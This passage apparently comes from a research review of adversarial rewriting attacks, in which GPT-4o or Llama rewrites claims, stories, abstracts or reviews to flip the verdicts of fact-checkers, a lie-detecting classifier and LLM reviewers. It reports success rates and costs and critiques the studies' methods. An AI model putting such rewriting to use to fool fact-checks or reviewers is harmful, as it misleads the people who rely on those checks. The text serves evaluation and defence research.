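Bethany and colleagues attacked systems that look up evidence before they judge a claim. Three of them use large language models and web search, while the fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches words. The attacker sees only whether the system calls the claim true or false. GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and in the full attack a second copy of GPT-4o revises the instructions after each failure. Bethany and colleagues used 500 political claims and report these success rates:

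| System | Best older attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, from the company Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The older attacks, including TextFooler and CLARE, were at a large disadvantage. They need confidence scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a RoBERTa model trained for the purpose, then tried the results on the real systems. The attacks were also allowed only ten queries. The claims average 103 characters, or about 17 words, so if that limit applied to the RoBERTa model, TextFooler could not have finished ranking the words in an average-length claim.

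Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access, but argue that the middle column shows that rewriting is the main reason for the gap. That column can't show this, because the version with fixed instructions also had direct access to the real systems. Running a label-only substitution attack such as HQA-Attack directly against the same systems would have been a fairer comparison. The two rewriting columns do show that revising the instructions adds 2 to 10 points.

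The full attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 and takes 45 to 90 seconds per claim. At the prices in the paper, $0.30 buys at least 20,000 tokens, while the sentence being altered has about 25. If a typical claim costs $0.40, each successful attack costs about $2.00 against Sonar and $1.00 against Verifact. The attack reaches 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds, so most of the later spending goes to claims on which it never succeeds.

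The check that a rewrite kept the claim's meaning also relied on GPT-4o, together with two similarity scores. Three annotators helped set the thresholds for those scores on 200 other pairs, but nobody rated the final rewrites. The share of valid rewrites and the cost per valid example are therefore unknown.

The researchers also tested a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before the system checks it. The attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL and by about half on Sonar and Verifact. They seem to have applied the defence to finished rewrites, so an attack that could query the defended system might do better.

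### People and a language model against a lie detector

Pfründer and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a 2024 successor of BERT, to tell true personal stories from invented ones, which it does with 78% accuracy. Llama 3.3 and 330 people rewrote stories to reverse the classifier's prediction, with up to ten attempts each. Both received the classifier's confidence after every attempt.

| | Llama 3.3 | People |
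|---|---|---|
| Invented story accepted as true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| True story rejected as invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |
| Attempts needed for the best version | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Across both directions combined, Llama succeeded in about 54% of cases, almost the same rate as people. The main result is that Llama's rewriting makes nearly any story look true to this classifier, which the overall success rate alone doesn't show.

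When Llama was prompted only to paraphrase, with no mention of lies or classifiers, a single attempt got 35.4% of the invented stories classified as "true". With the adversarial instructions, the first attempt did so for 53.8%. Paraphrasing in general could therefore account for about two thirds of the first-attempt success. The other two studies don't report this control, and some of their success may also come from paraphrasing in general.

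Another 349 people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each text follows from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and the human versions 3.15. Before calculating the success rates, Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human versions but none of Llama's. They had already dropped 52 of Llama's 330 cases because at least one version in each was too short.

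The three-sentence summary makes this a lenient test of meaning, because a rewrite can lose many details that the summary never contained. In one story, the narrator picks up a niece at about nine and they decide to forget their diets over waffles. The human version keeps the time and the diets, but Llama's leaves out both and adds that the day would "create lasting memories". Nobody rated naturalness separately.

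### Whether fluent rewriting keeps the meaning

Adversarial rewriting can preserve a text's meaning if the attack includes a constraint on meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the attack rewrites research paper abstracts to influence a language model that reviews them. Annotators scored these rewrites about as high as ordinary paraphrases for meaning and naturalness. A method without such a constraint got moderate scores for naturalness but did not preserve the meaning.

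Automatic checks don't always catch a loss of meaning. Sultana and colleagues read spam messages that the simpler version of their attack had generated with Llama 3. Many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet Llama, used as the judge, had given them high similarity scores. In *SPARTA* (2025), which tests paraphrased requests to an image-analysis model, a check based on the language model Qwen3 also accepted many texts that weren't true paraphrases. One of the attacks produced some texts so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

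These failures are harder to notice than word substitution errors. Anyone can see that "one of the liest movies" is wrong, but a smooth sentence can omit a detail without looking wrong. Readers have to compare a rewrite with its original to judge whether it is valid, so a test that only measures whether the text looks human will miss most omissions.

### Perplexity when a similar model wrote the text

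A language model mostly generates words to which it assigns high probability. If the model that measures perplexity was trained on similar text, the perplexity score will be low almost automatically.

The figures from Bethany and colleagues fit this. The original claims, which people had written or spoken, had an average perplexity of 207, and the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111, depending on the system attacked. By this measure the human sentences are the least natural of all. But the rewrites were 28% to 54% longer, and their score on a standard formula for reading ease fell from 64 to between 40 and 43, roughly from the level of a 14-year-old to that of a college student. (Part of the drop in perplexity may come from the extra length, since later words have more context to predict them.)

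For word substitution, a rise in perplexity is a rough sign of damage. For text from a writer model, a perplexity far below the original's can also be a warning, because it may mark the text as machine-written. A fairer measure would count distance from the original in both directions. On a logarithmic scale, a rewrite that lowered perplexity from 207 to 73 would then score the same as a substitution that raised it from 207 to 587. This would still measure only how typical the text is. None of the three studies directly asked readers whether such rewrites made them suspicious, though the linguists' comparison of naturalness comes close.

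### Older attacks on newer victims

Researchers have repeated some of the word-substitution experiments on larger and newer models, but only in part. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, note that most earlier label-only work attacked BERT-type models. They turned to Llama 3 and Mistral, and had their attack ask the victim how confident it was, as a replacement for the missing score. (The "contextual" attack of Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, still swaps single words and was tested on BERT and older networks.)

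Wang and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on GPT-4o as well as on DistilBERT. The texts are film reviews with five possible labels, from very negative to very positive:

| Attack | DistilBERT: success, queries | GPT-4o: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | 37.5%, 34 | 36.3%, 7 |
| LeapAttack | 41.4%, 54 | 36.2%, 7 |
| LimeAttack | 20.3%, 25 | 31.1%, 25 |
| Confidence elicitation | 42.8%, 46 | 55.6%, 12 |

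GPT-4o seems about as easy to mislead as DistilBERT, a model from 2019. But with five labels, an attack counts as successful even if it only changes the predicted label from "negative" to "very negative", and Wang and colleagues don't report how often a harmless change of wording changes the label too. Their results for GPT-4.1 are less reliable, because the success rates, similarities and query counts of HQA-Attack and LeapAttack are identical on two different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

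Przybyła and colleagues also found that larger classifiers were not clearly harder to mislead. With 50 queries, BERT-Attack misled a 7-billion-parameter Gemma classifier on 36.3% of the propaganda texts and 33.1% of the fact-checking texts, both slightly higher than the rates for BERT. Belde and colleagues had similar results with Llama 3.

None of these tests includes a leading model from the second half of 2026, and none repeats the earlier reader surveys with sentences written to fool a newer model. Sentences written to fool BERT were already often clumsy. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the texts HQA-Attack produced with the smallest query budget, and it rated 13% to 50% of them fluent, depending on the dataset.
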